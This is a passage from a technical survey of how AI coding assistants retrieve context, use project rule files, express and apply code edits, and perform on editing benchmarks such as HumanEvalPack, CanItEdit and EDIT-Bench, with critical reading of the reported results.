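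Finding the code was not always enough, since between 18% and 44% of the context that the models retrieved went unused in the final patch. With GPT-5, none of four more complex harnesses read a larger share of the needed lines than the simple one. Three of the four still had higher resolve rates, up to 51.2%, so a harness must help in some way besides improving search.

Qin and Xie tested the effect of irrelevant code more directly, in a pilot with 45 tasks. An agent had to choose up to three relevant files, and it started with no files, random irrelevant ones or the right ones. Its score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.32 with no files and 0.34 with random ones. The random files didn't measurably worsen its choices, but the agent made more than twice as many tool calls. Starting with the right files raised the score to 0.63. The agent made no edits, so the pilot can't show whether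 irrelevant code leads to worse patches.

In *CodeGrep* (2026), adding retrieved code improved an agent's patches only if the retrieval was precise enough. The specially trained search model raised the resolve rate by just 1.2 percentage points. Its larger benefit was a 19% reduction in tokens on the tasks the agent solved. If a developer already knows that `login.py` matters, attaching it is therefore worthwhile, if only to save the agent some searching, but attaching the whole folder probably isn't.

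### Project rule files

A rule file gives the model the same written guidance with every request. Common names are `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, and tools load them differently. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Gemini CLI merges rules from several places. Hermes uses the first file it finds from a ranked list, so if a project has both `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, it reads only the higher-ranked one. Mistral Vibe loads a subfolder's rules only when the agent reads a file in that subfolder.

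Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether rule files help agents solve real issues. Four agents worked with and without rules on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written rule files, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4% on average, while model-generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. All three differences could be due to chance. The generated files increased costs by 20% or more, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

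The agents followed the rules. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for some of the extra cost. Many rule files include an overview of the project's layout, but these overviews did not help agents reach the right files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, though the study was too small to exclude a modest one. When an agent nearly solved a task, it had usually made a coding mistake that no fact in the context file would have prevented. One file did seem to save time. It contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning in every prompt, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per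 task instead of 3.7.

Both studies judged the results by tests, which rarely check whether new code follows a project's conventions. A rule such as "lookup functions return None when nothing matches" might not change the resolve rate but could still save a reviewer from repeatedly asking for the same correction. It wouldn't prevent an inline edit from breaking `log_in`, however, because the rule gives the model the convention but not the caller's code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting rule files to specific instructions that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't already contain.

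## How does the model's answer become a change in the file?

A language model can only produce text, so the assistant needs a way to turn that text into new file contents. For some inline edits, the editor simply replaces the selected lines with the model's answer. An agent can change any part of any file, so its answer must also specify which file to change and where.

The model states its change in an edit format, and the apply step carries it out. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff describes the change from an old version *F* to a new version *F′*, and Patch rebuilds the new version from the old one and that description:

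Patch(*F*, Diff(*F*, *F′*)) = *F′*

A diff program compares two existing versions of a file, but a model has only the current file, *F*, and the request, so it has to describe the change before the new version exists.

### One edit in five formats

In the `find_user` example, the function takes up lines 12 to 16 of `users.py`. Suppose it is also the last thing in the file. Its final line, `raise UserNotFound(email)`, should become `return None`.

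The simplest format is the whole file. The model writes out all 16 lines again, 15 of them unchanged, and the apply step overwrites the old file.

A unified diff, which version-control programs such as Git use, contains the change and usually up to three unchanged lines on either side:

```diff
--- users.py
+++ users.py
@@ -13,4 +13,4 @@
     for user in load_users():
         if user.email == email:
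             return user
-    raise UserNotFound(email)
+    return None
```

The line with the @ signs gives the position. Four lines starting at line 13 of the old file become four lines starting at line 13 of the new one.

A search-and-replace block has no line numbers. The model copies the old text and then writes the new text, as in this example in Aider's notation:

```text
users.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
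            return user
    raise UserNotFound(email)
=======
            return user
    return None
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a similar format for its Claude models. The model sends the harness a structured request with the old and new text in separate fields:

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "users.py",
  "old_str": "    raise UserNotFound(email)",
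  "new_str": "    return None"
}
```

OpenAI's format, V4A, looks like a unified diff but locates each change by the surrounding code. One patch can cover several files, so this one also repairs `log_in`:

```text
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: users.py
@@ def find_user(email):
     for user in load_users():
         if user.email == email:
             return user
-    raise UserNotFound(email)
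+    return None
*** Update File: login.py
@@ def log_in(email):
-    try:
-        user = find_user(email)
-    except UserNotFound:
+    user = find_user(email)
+    if user is None:
         return "No account with that address"
     return start_session(user)
*** End Patch
```

Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, makes all its file changes in the V4A diff format (Vaughan, *The V4A Diff Format*, 2026). In its GPT-4.1 prompting guide, OpenAI reports that search-and-replace blocks and an XML-like format also had high success rates in its tests. Both leave out line numbers and give the exact old and new code.

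### How each format fails

When the model returns the whole file, the main risk is missing code. The model may replace a long stretch of code with a comment such as `# ... rest of the file unchanged`. If the apply step saves that answer as is, it deletes the code that the comment replaced. Copying the whole file also gives the model more chances to make unneeded changes.

Unified diffs fail when the model miscounts. Suppose it writes 12 instead of 13 in the header. A tool that relies only on the line numbers will make the change one line too early, deleting `return user` and leaving the `raise` line in place:

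```python
def find_user(email):
    for user in load_users():
        if user.email == email:
    return None
    raise UserNotFound(email)
```

Python can't run this, because the `if` has no body. A stricter tool would compare the unchanged lines with the file and reject the patch.

Search and replace avoids counting, but the old text may appear more than once. If a `delete_user` function earlier in the file also ends with `raise UserNotFound(email)`, the Anthropic-style request above has two matches. If the harness replaced both, trying to delete an unknown user would no longer cause an error. Anthropic recommends that the harness report the number of matches and ask the model for more context. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* gives the same advice and warns that short fragments can also appear in comments or unrelated code.

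OpenAI's published code for applying V4A patches uses the first match it finds without checking for others, and it ignores an @@ line that it can't find in the file. A patch containing only the removed and added lines could therefore change `delete_user` by mistake, without any warning. OpenAI tells the model to include three lines of context on each side, and to name the function if that isn't enough, which makes this mistake unlikely.

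Sometimes the old text doesn't match anything in the file. Anthropic's format requires an exact match, including whitespace, so the search fails if the file uses tabs and the model writes spaces. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, models also copy line numbers from the file listing into their replacement text, or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones.

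To handle whitespace errors, OpenAI's code first looks for an exact match. If that fails, it ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and then spaces at both ends. This helps it find the right place but does not correct the new code. If the model had indented everything in `find_user` by two spaces too few, the third attempt would find the right lines, but the code would then insert a badly indented `return None`, which Python would reject.

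The file may also change while the model is working or while the developer is reviewing the edit. If the developer adds two lines at the top of `users.py`, the line numbers in a unified diff are off by two. A search-and-replace block still works, because the text around the edit is the same. A whole-file answer based on the old version erases the two new lines, unless the harness detects the change.

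When an edit fails with an error, the model can usually try again, but the failed attempt stays in the conversation. *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz's account of Cursor's agent, says that such errors waste tokens and make the model's later decisions worse.

### How long is each answer?

The formats differ much more in length when the file is large. The table illustrates this with made-up but plausible numbers: a three-line change in a 1,000-line file, with 10 tokens per line and a model that writes 100 tokens per second.

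| Format | What the model writes | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1,000 lines | 10,000 | 100 s |
| Unified diff | 3 old, 3 new, 6 unchanged and 3 header lines | 150 | 1.5 s |
| Search-and-replace block | 5 old and 5 new lines, the file name and 3 markers | 140 | 1.4 s |
| Anthropic's string replacement | 3 old and 3 new lines, the command and the path | 80 | 0.8 s |
| OpenAI's patch | 3 old, 3 new, 6 unchanged and 4 marker lines | 160 | 1.6 s |
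| Rewrite of one 30-line function | 30 old and 30 new lines and 1 marker | 610 | 6.1 s |

Among the short formats, the differences in length hardly matter. What matters more is how reliably a given model can write each one.

The format a model uses to edit a file depends partly on its training. According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI's models learned to edit files with patches, and Anthropic's with string replacement. Either kind of model can use the other's format, but it then uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on.

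Newer models may be less flexible about edit formats. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they used the edit tool in Pi, a coding harness not made by Anthropic. The edit itself was usually correct, but Pi rejected the request and asked the model to try again. Older Claude models did not do this. His theory, as Willison (2026) summarizes it, is that Anthropic trained the newer models specifically on Claude Code's edit tool. If so, a model's score in any harness depends partly on whether the harness offers a familiar format.

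### Why diffs are hard for models

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the format from the effect of earlier training. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of each of three open models for each format, using the same example edits. They then tested each copy on four sets of short Python tasks, one of which has two stages and gives two scores. The table shows the average of the five scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

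| What the model learned to write | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| The whole code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff with no unchanged lines | 14.1% |
| Unified diff with three unchanged lines on each side | 33.2% |
| Unified diff as above, with numbered lines in the prompt | 37.7% |
| Diff located by its text, with old and new lines mixed | 45.1% |
| Diff located by its text, with the old block before the new one | 54.4% |
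| BlockDiff | 56.0% |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% |
| FuncDiff or the whole code, as the model chose | 58.0% |

Line numbers lowered the score most, even when the model could see them in the prompt. Removing them from a diff with three unchanged lines raised the score by about 12 points, and separating the old code from the new raised it by another 9. OpenAI's patch format also mixes old and new lines, but OpenAI trained its models extensively to write it, so this result from a small model may not apply to those models.

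The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to fragmented hunks. A hunk is one continuous piece of a diff, and in an ordinary diff it can start in the middle of a loop and stop halfway through a condition. Models learn mainly from complete, well-formed code, so they rarely see such fragments in training.

Another, simpler explanation is that the ordinary text-located diff, alone among the formats Cheng and colleagues compared, often failed to apply because the model copied too little old code to identify a unique place in the file. Making the model copy whole blocks helps with both this problem and fragmentation, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

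### Diffs that follow the structure of the code

BlockDiff and FuncDiff, the two formats that Cheng and colleagues designed, replace complete blocks of code. To prepare the training examples, the researchers ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, and obtained a syntax tree. In the tree for `find_user`, the function contains a loop, and the loop contains an `if` statement. They then converted each example edit in four steps:

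1. Compute an ordinary diff between the old and new code.
2. Match each changed part to the smallest block, or run of neighbouring blocks, that contains it.
3. If the text of that block appears elsewhere in the code, add neighbouring blocks, then the enclosing block, until the text is unique.
4. Merge overlapping changes, and merge separate changes inside the same block into one.

BlockDiff can use blocks as small as a loop or an `if` statement, whereas FuncDiff ignores these and works with whole functions. If a developer wanted to change only the comparison `user.email == email`, BlockDiff could rewrite the two-line `if` statement, but FuncDiff would rewrite all five lines of the function. The `raise` line is outside the loop and belongs directly to the function, so for the `find_user` edit both formats would produce roughly this:

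```diff
-def find_user(email):
-    for user in load_users():
-        if user.email == email:
-            return user
-    raise UserNotFound(email)
+def find_user(email):
+    for user in load_users():
+        if user.email == email:
+            return user
+    return None
```

The apply step needs no parser. It searches for the old block and replaces it, in well under a thousandth of a second.

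For short code, copying the old block and writing the new one can take more tokens than writing out the whole new code once. The researchers therefore also used a method called AdaEdit to train versions of the models that choose between a diff and the whole new code. For every training example, they counted the tokens in each format and kept only the shorter one as the correct answer. The trained model starts its answer by naming the format, then uses it.

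The smallest Qwen model picked the shorter format more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, given written instructions and one example instead of training, did so 57% of the time when choosing between BlockDiff and whole code. DeepSeek-V3.2 often produced ordinary unified diffs, which the apply step couldn't use.

With FuncDiff and AdaEdit, all three models scored slightly higher than with whole code, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Such small differences are best read as a tie. The gain was in length. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, the results for the smallest Qwen model were:

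| Format | Pass@1 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 39.8% | 648 |
| BlockDiff | 38.7% | 570 |
| BlockDiff with AdaEdit | 37.9% | 466 |
| FuncDiff | 40.8% | 547 |
| FuncDiff with AdaEdit | 40.7% | 482 |

AdaEdit reduced the output by 26% to 28% compared with generating the whole code. The reduction was over 30% for the group of tasks with the longest code.

Latency was measured as the number of tokens a model must write before the editor can show anything useful. The editor can show a diff after its first hunk, but it can show whole code only once the code is complete. Diffs alone still reduced latency little across the benchmarks, and the ordinary text-located diff had higher latency on average than whole code. Adding AdaEdit reduced latency.

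These savings are small compared with the 1,000-line illustration because the test code was short. The longest benchmark averaged about 320 tokens of input, or roughly 30 lines. In the main training set, the diff was the shorter choice in only about a fifth to a quarter of the examples. The savings should be much larger for the files developers usually work on, but the study does not show whether accuracy would be as high.

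### Apply models

An assistant can also divide the work between two models. The main model writes a rough sketch of the edit, and a smaller, faster apply model merges it into the file. For `find_user`, the sketch might be:

```python
def find_user(email):
    # ... existing code ...
    return None
```

The apply model receives the old file and the sketch, and writes the whole new file. The main model no longer has to copy old code exactly, but its sketch may be ambiguous. Read literally, this sketch keeps all the existing code, including the `raise` line, and adds a `return None` after it that would never run. The apply model has to infer that `return None` replaces the `raise` line.

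Cursor announced a model for this in May 2024, in a post called *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*. The model had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Fireworks AI, which hosted it, says that leading models then, such as GPT-4o, were slow and inaccurate on large edits and tended to leave code out. At 1,000 tokens a second, rewriting the 1,000-line file in the illustration would take ten seconds.

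A year later, Cursor gave its agent a search-and-replace tool for long files, starting with Anthropic's models. In an example from *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), the tool made editing a file from the Postgres database nearly twice as fast. The apply model remained in use for a time. In the forum thread *Agent delegating to "apply" module is not working well*, a user who had tried Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that a separate model seemed to be applying the edits. The user thought the main model's instructions were too vague, which led the apply model to make unrequested changes.

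Heule and Katz's later account describes only two edit formats, patches for OpenAI's models and string replacement for Anthropic's. Ordinary code can apply both, so Cursor's agent has little need for an apply model, though the account doesn't state outright that Cursor retired it. Grok Build kept Cursor's harness.

Other companies have continued to develop apply models. Bhakta (2025), in *We Hit 10,500 Tokens/Sec on B200*, reported that Morph's apply model wrote 10,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia chip and that most file edits took one to three seconds.

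### Using the old file as a draft

Fireworks AI ran Cursor's model with speculative decoding, a technique that suits edits particularly well. A model normally runs its whole network once for every token it writes. But given a draft of the next tokens, it can check them all in a single run by computing which token it would have chosen at each position. The software keeps only the draft tokens before the first mismatch, then adds the model's own token at that position. If every token matches, it keeps the whole draft and adds one more token from the model.

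The draft usually comes from a smaller model, but in an edit the old file can serve as the draft, because most of it will stay the same. For `find_user`, the model's output would match the old code up to `raise`, which it would replace with `return`. The model would then write the rest of that line, and the software could go back to drafting from the old file.

Let *a* be the probability that the model accepts a draft token, and *g* the number of tokens in the draft. Assume that *a* is the same for every token and that each acceptance is independent of the others. A pass always produces at least one token. It produces a second if the model accepts the first draft token, which has probability *a*, and a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore:

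1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*g* = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

If *a* = 0.95 and *g* = 16, then *a*^17 is about 0.418, and the result is (1 − 0.418) / 0.05, or about 11.6 tokens per pass out of a maximum of 17.

The independence assumption doesn't really hold for edits. The model accepts long unchanged stretches in full, and most rejections cluster where the code changes. The speed-up is also smaller than the number of tokens per pass, because checking 17 tokens in a pass takes somewhat longer than writing one, and a separate draft model adds time.

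*Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents EfficientEdit, a system built around this idea. It uses the old code as the draft until the main model's output differs from it. A small model trained on edits then drafts the new code, and the main model checks it. When the end of the new code matches some of the remaining old code, the system goes back to using the old code as the draft.

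EfficientEdit was tested with two large models on two benchmarks. CanItEdit has 105 Python editing tasks, with both short and detailed instructions. In CodeIF-Bench, the model edits code from an earlier round of conversation. The table compares EfficientEdit with writing one token at a time.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B speed-up | Its pass@1 | DeepSeek-Coder-33B speed-up | Its pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
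| CanItEdit, short instructions | 5.4× | 54.3% → 55.2% | 10.4× | 49.5% → 48.5% |
| CanItEdit, detailed instructions | 5.4× | 68.6% → 70.5% | 8.0× | 60.0% → 59.0% |
| CodeIF-Bench, stand-alone code | 6.1× | 43.1% → 43.1% | 9.6× | 35.8% → 36.5% |
| CodeIF-Bench, code within a larger file | 8.3× | 4.2% → 4.5% | 13.1× | 8.4% → 8.7% |

Standard speculative decoding, with a small model writing the whole draft, made the same models only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Most of the improvement came from using the old code, which alone raised Qwen's speed-up from 1.7 to 4.7 times with short CanItEdit instructions, with no change in pass@1.

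Pass@1 changes slightly in the full system because EfficientEdit relaxes the check on new code. Where the main model's prediction is uncertain, EfficientEdit accepts any of that model's top few choices. Removing this check altogether lowered DeepSeek's pass@1 on the detailed instructions from 60.0% to 47.6%.

DeepSeek's speed-ups are larger partly because it sometimes failed to follow the instruction and returned the code unchanged. EfficientEdit could confirm an unchanged file quickly, in some cases more than 50 times as fast as normal. The Qwen figures are therefore a better guide to the speed-up for successful edits.

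### Checks before the developer accepts

An edit can apply perfectly and still be wrong, so harnesses can run further checks. The quickest is to parse the new file, which would catch the `if` with no body and the badly indented `return None`. A linter can run next. After the two-file patch, it would warn that `login.py` imports `UserNotFound` but no longer uses it. A type checker, which works out what kind of value each variable can hold, might warn that `user` could now be `None` in `send_invoice`.

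Tests can catch changes in behaviour if at least one of them uses an unknown email address. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* advises harness developers to run tests or linters after a series of patches and send any failures back to the model. When Cursor first developed its agent in late 2024, it showed the model lint and type errors after every edit. According to Heule and Katz, Cursor has since removed most such guardrails because newer models are better at selecting the information they need.

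Edits to several files can also fail halfway. If the change to `users.py` succeeds but the change to `login.py` doesn't, `log_in` no longer handles unknown addresses. OpenAI's published code for V4A avoids some of these cases because it matches every part of a patch before it writes any file. In the newer tool, each request covers only one file, so the harness developer has to decide whether one failure should cancel the other changes.

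The developer then accepts or discards the result in a diff view. The editor can create this view by comparing the old and new files, so a one-line change looks the same whether the model wrote one line or the whole file. Zed fixed a bug that made its agent's review diff show overwritten files as entirely new, with no removed lines, which made it impossible to see what had changed.

Even a correct diff view shows only the files that the agent edited. If it fixes `log_in` but not `send_invoice` in `billing.py`, that file won't appear in the view, and a developer who reads every changed line could still miss the problem.

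To undo an edit, the assistant needs a copy of the old version. Anthropic's original editing tool had an undo command, but the company removed it in April 2025 and now advises developers to make backups before an edit. Cursor's checkpoints let developers undo a whole series of edits. Restoring the files does not undo an agent's other actions. If the agent ran a command that deleted database records, for example, the developer has to recover them separately.

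## How well do models carry out short edits in a single file?

Most early coding benchmarks tested whether models could write a new function from a description. In 2023, researchers released two that tested changes to existing code. HumanEvalPack presents each problem as both a writing task and a fixing task, which allows a direct comparison. CanItEdit contains only editing tasks, each with two versions of the instruction, one detailed and one terse.

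### Writing and fixing the same functions

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, built HumanEvalPack from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming problems. They prepared each problem in six programming languages and inserted a bug by hand into every correct solution. The faulty code still ran but gave a wrong result. In the first problem, the function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The faulty version forgets to ignore the sign of the difference, so it answers "yes" for almost any list. The repair takes one line:

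```diff
-                distance = elem - elem2
+                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
```

The table shows the Python results for OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, and for OctoCoder, an open model that the researchers trained themselves.

| Task | What the model received | GPT-4 | OctoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A description of the function | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| Fix | The faulty function and its tests | 47.0% | 30.4% |
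| Fix, easier version | The faulty function and a description | 88.4% | 53.8% |
| Explain | A correct function without its description | 64.6% | 35.1% |

The researchers scored each explanation by asking the same model to rebuild the code from it, then running the tests on the result.

GPT-4 did about 40 points worse at fixing functions than at writing them when only the tests showed what the function should do. The gap disappeared when it was given a description instead of the tests, so its main difficulty seems to have been working out what the function should do. This fits the later RealSWE result, in which most of the loss on bug fixes came from leaving out the expected behaviour.

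In the easier version, though, a model can ignore the faulty code and write the function again from the description, as Muennighoff and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4 was good at editing. Rewriting the function is harmless in a short exercise but would be over-editing in a real project.

Models often failed by returning the faulty function unchanged, and sometimes by adding a new bug. Bugs that required deleting code were the hardest.

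GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score for writing code in 2023, so we would probably learn little about current models from these problems. CanItEdit and its main successor, EDIT-Bench, test only editing, so they can't measure today's gap between writing and editing.

### Detailed and terse instructions

Eight experienced programmers wrote CanItEdit's 105 Python problems. Each problem has detailed and terse instructions that should lead to the same edit. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) quotes a terse one: "Edit the C4 class and its methods to represent the C8 group." C4 and C8 are mathematical groups that can describe rotations by quarter turns and eighth turns, respectively. To make the edit, the model has to apply this background knowledge and identify which methods need to change.

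In the EfficientEdit tests, the extra detail was worth about 14 points to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about 10 to DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

CanItEdit has fairly thorough tests. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026), an audit of editing benchmarks, reports a median of 13 tests per problem. The benchmark's makers also checked that each set of tests failed on the old code and passed on the correct new code. The choice of problems is weaker, since about 69% concern algorithms and none involve the web pages or server code that many developers work on. Programmers also wrote the instructions specifically for a benchmark, so even the terse ones are tidier than what people type at work.

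### How EDIT-Bench turned real requests into tests

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) based *EDIT-Bench* on requests from developers' daily work. To collect them, they built a VS Code extension with an inline edit feature like those in Copilot and Cursor. Developers selected code, typed a request, and either chose between answers from two models or rejected both. In return for their data, they got free access to leading models.

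The researchers then narrowed the collection down to requests they could test:

| Stage | Requests left |
|---|---|
| Edits accepted by 458 users | 2,672 |
| Python and JavaScript only | Just over 1,700 |
| Without near-duplicates and trivial or stylistic requests | About 470 |
| With working tests | 108 |

Five experienced programmers wrote the tests. They used the request, the file, the selection and the cursor position to work out what the developer wanted, then wrote tests that would accept different ways of doing it. They dropped requests that were still too ambiguous. A second programmer reviewed each set of tests.

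Chi and colleagues first tried having a coding agent write the tests. Its tests often checked for particular text in the source code, even after it was told to avoid this. Every model scored 0% on the fully automatic version, so the tests were either broken or far too strict. The agent was good at installing packages and preparing the test environment, so they kept using it for those tasks.

The final requests are informal. One reads "do not use R style, use python style", and others are just a pasted error message. In the shortest example, the developer typed "remove" without selecting any code to delete. The test writers therefore concluded that the developer wanted working versions of the file's faulty functions for removing points and connections from a network.

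Additions made up 43% of the requests, modifications of existing features 27%, bug fixes 22% and optimizations 8%. The median selection was 138 tokens, and the whole file was typically closer to 4,500. At ten tokens per line, that is about 14 lines out of 450.

Most of the developers wrote in English, but some wrote in Russian, Spanish, Chinese or Polish. To balance the languages, the researchers used GPT-4o to translate each of the 108 problems into the other four, giving 540 in total.

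### Results for 40 models

Each model received the request, the whole file and the selected code, along with an instruction to change only the selection. It had one attempt and had to write out the entire file. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the 540 problems. None of the other 39 models reached 60%.

The models did best on bug fixes, averaging 52.2%, compared with 44.6% on optimizations and 39.6% on feature additions. This seems at odds with the HumanEvalPack results. One possible reason is that many of these developers pasted in an error message, which helps the model find the bug. A feature request leaves more decisions to the model, which may make a sensible choice that the tests don't accept. The averages also come from few original problems: about 46 additions, 24 fixes and nine optimizations.

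Chi and colleagues labeled a problem hard if at most 20 of the 40 models solved it. Requests in the hard problems were just over a fifth as long as those in the easier ones, while the selected code was slightly longer. This fits the finding from Google's Transform Code that failed requests often leave out details the model needs. However, request lengths varied widely (mean 238 characters, standard deviation 738), so a few long error messages among the easier problems could explain part of the difference.

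Some failures had little to do with understanding the request. GPT-5 with its default settings scored below the smaller GPT-5 mini, and the researchers found simple mistakes, such as in indentation, among its failures. Having to copy out a long file may have contributed. Many assistants now use shorter edit formats, so EDIT-Bench scores may not match what the same models achieve in an editor.

### Does it help to show the selection and cursor?

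For seven of the models, Chi and colleagues repeated the test with less and with more information about where the developer was working.

| Model | Request and file | With selection | With selection and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
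| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |

Showing the selection helped five models and hurt two, with an average gain of only 0.7 points. These figures don't really support the researchers' claim that the selection is crucial to performance. Adding the cursor position made little difference on average, though GLM 4.6's score dropped by almost 12 points.

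Only the prompts with a selection also included an instruction to leave the rest of the file unchanged. That instruction could lower the score whenever a correct edit needed a change elsewhere, such as a new import at the top of the file. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the selection from that of the instruction.

The experiment also leaves out the protection that an inline edit gives to code outside the selection, because every model rewrote the whole file.

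### Comparison with other benchmarks

Models' scores on EDIT-Bench correlate only weakly with their scores on three other benchmarks. For 17 models, the correlation was 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, and 0.32 with SWE-bench, which tests fixes for reported issues in whole repositories. For 30 models, the correlation was 0.11 with the coding part of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

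Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that real edits require different skills. They may be right, but the correlations are too uncertain to show it. With 17 models, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.65. Random error in the EDIT-Bench scores would also make the correlations look weaker than they are.

### How precise are the scores?

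If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent problems, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for Claude Sonnet 4's 64.8% is about 2.1 points with *n* = 540. But the five language versions of a problem contain the same code and ask for the same change, so a model that solves one will usually solve the others. Counting each problem once (*n* = 108) gives a more accurate standard error of 4.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 74%.

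Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that even among the 108 original problems, 31 share their code with at least one other problem, which leaves 86 distinct pieces of code. Eleven problems use nearly the same program for loading a set of images.

Comparing two models is more precise than this suggests because both attempt the same problems, but small differences in rank still mean little. The table shows some scores from Chi and colleagues' public leaderboard as of January 2026, when it listed 44 models.

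| Model | 108 originals | All 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| o3-mini | 63.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 56.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 49.3% |

On the original problems, five models score above 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4 leads the next model by only three problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, comes fifth. The list is too old to show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

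### Are the tests fair?

Some of EDIT-Bench's problems are impossible to solve. All 40 models failed 15 of the original problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of those failures to the benchmark itself. In one, a test requires the program to accept 5 as the sum 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7. Another depends on a file that the test environment never copies to the right place. Without these 11 problems, Claude Sonnet 4's score would rise from 64.8% to about 72%.

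The other four unsolved problems seem fair. One required a new method called `save_table`, and five of the 12 best models deleted the existing `print_table` method while adding it. Another required code that could do other work while waiting for files and web pages. Most of the 12 models added the right keywords but kept a web request that blocks everything else until it finishes.

Other tests are too lenient. EDIT-Bench has a median of four tests per problem, and 14 problems have only one. For the typical problem, the tests run 40% of the code in the file. They run a median of 86% of the edited lines but leave most of the unchanged code unchecked. One problem asks for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that added them would pass even if it also changed the size of the network's filters.

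Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur looked more closely at 39 problems whose tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. They estimate that for 59% of these, the tests would miss an unwanted change outside the requested edit. The estimate relies on labels from a language model, but it suggests that EDIT-Bench is better at checking whether a model made the requested change than whether it left everything else alone. Correcting both kinds of fault could raise or lower the scores.

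### Do the scores reflect everyday edits?

Models probably succeed at everyday edits more often than the scores suggest, because the researchers removed the easiest requests, such as adding a single parameter or a comment. Developers use inline edits for small jobs like these. In the full data from the extension, developers accepted one of the two answers 85.4% of the time. That isn't a success rate for a single model, since they had two answers to choose from and could accept an edit that later turned out to be wrong. They chose the answer on the left 50.8% of the time and the one on the right 34.6%, which may mean that some didn't compare the two carefully.

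On the other hand, the benchmark includes only requests for which the developer accepted an edit from one of the two models, so it leaves out some of the hardest or least clear requests.

EDIT-Bench also has an unusual mix of code. About 90% of its problems are in Python and the rest are in JavaScript, with none in TypeScript, Java or C#. AI and machine learning make up 36% of the problems, compared with 7% in Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's reference data on how developers use AI for coding. The benchmark has no documentation tasks, and its scores are limited evidence of how well models refactor, since most requests are for changes to what the program does.

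### Dividing an edit among several agents

A model with one attempt can't test its work. Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEdit*, studied what happens when it can. Their system divides each edit among three agents that all use OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

1. The planner reads the request and the code, and lists the changes to make.
2. The editor makes those changes and is told to leave unrelated code alone.
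3. The verifier runs the tests. If any fail, ordinary software turns the error log into a short report, and the editor tries again, up to three times.

SAFEdit solved 68.6% of the 445 problems it was tested on, which is 3.8 points above Claude Sonnet 4's published score. The other 95 of the 540 problems were excluded because their tests were broken or because the selection and cursor added no information.

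That comparison is unfair because the tests that determined SAFEdit's score also provided its feedback, while Claude Sonnet 4 received no test results. The two scores also come from different sets of problems. SAFEdit solved only 51.2% on its first attempt, and retries added the other 17.4 points. A developer who types "make this handle empty files" rarely has a test ready for the new behaviour.

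A better comparison is with a single agent that used the same model, tests and limit on attempts. It solved 60.0% of the problems, 8.6 points fewer. Dividing the work may help, but the 445 problems are only 89 originals, each in five languages, and 8.6 points equals about eight originals. Tarshish and colleagues don't report how GPT-4.1 does alone with one attempt, so it is unclear whether the planner improved the first edit.

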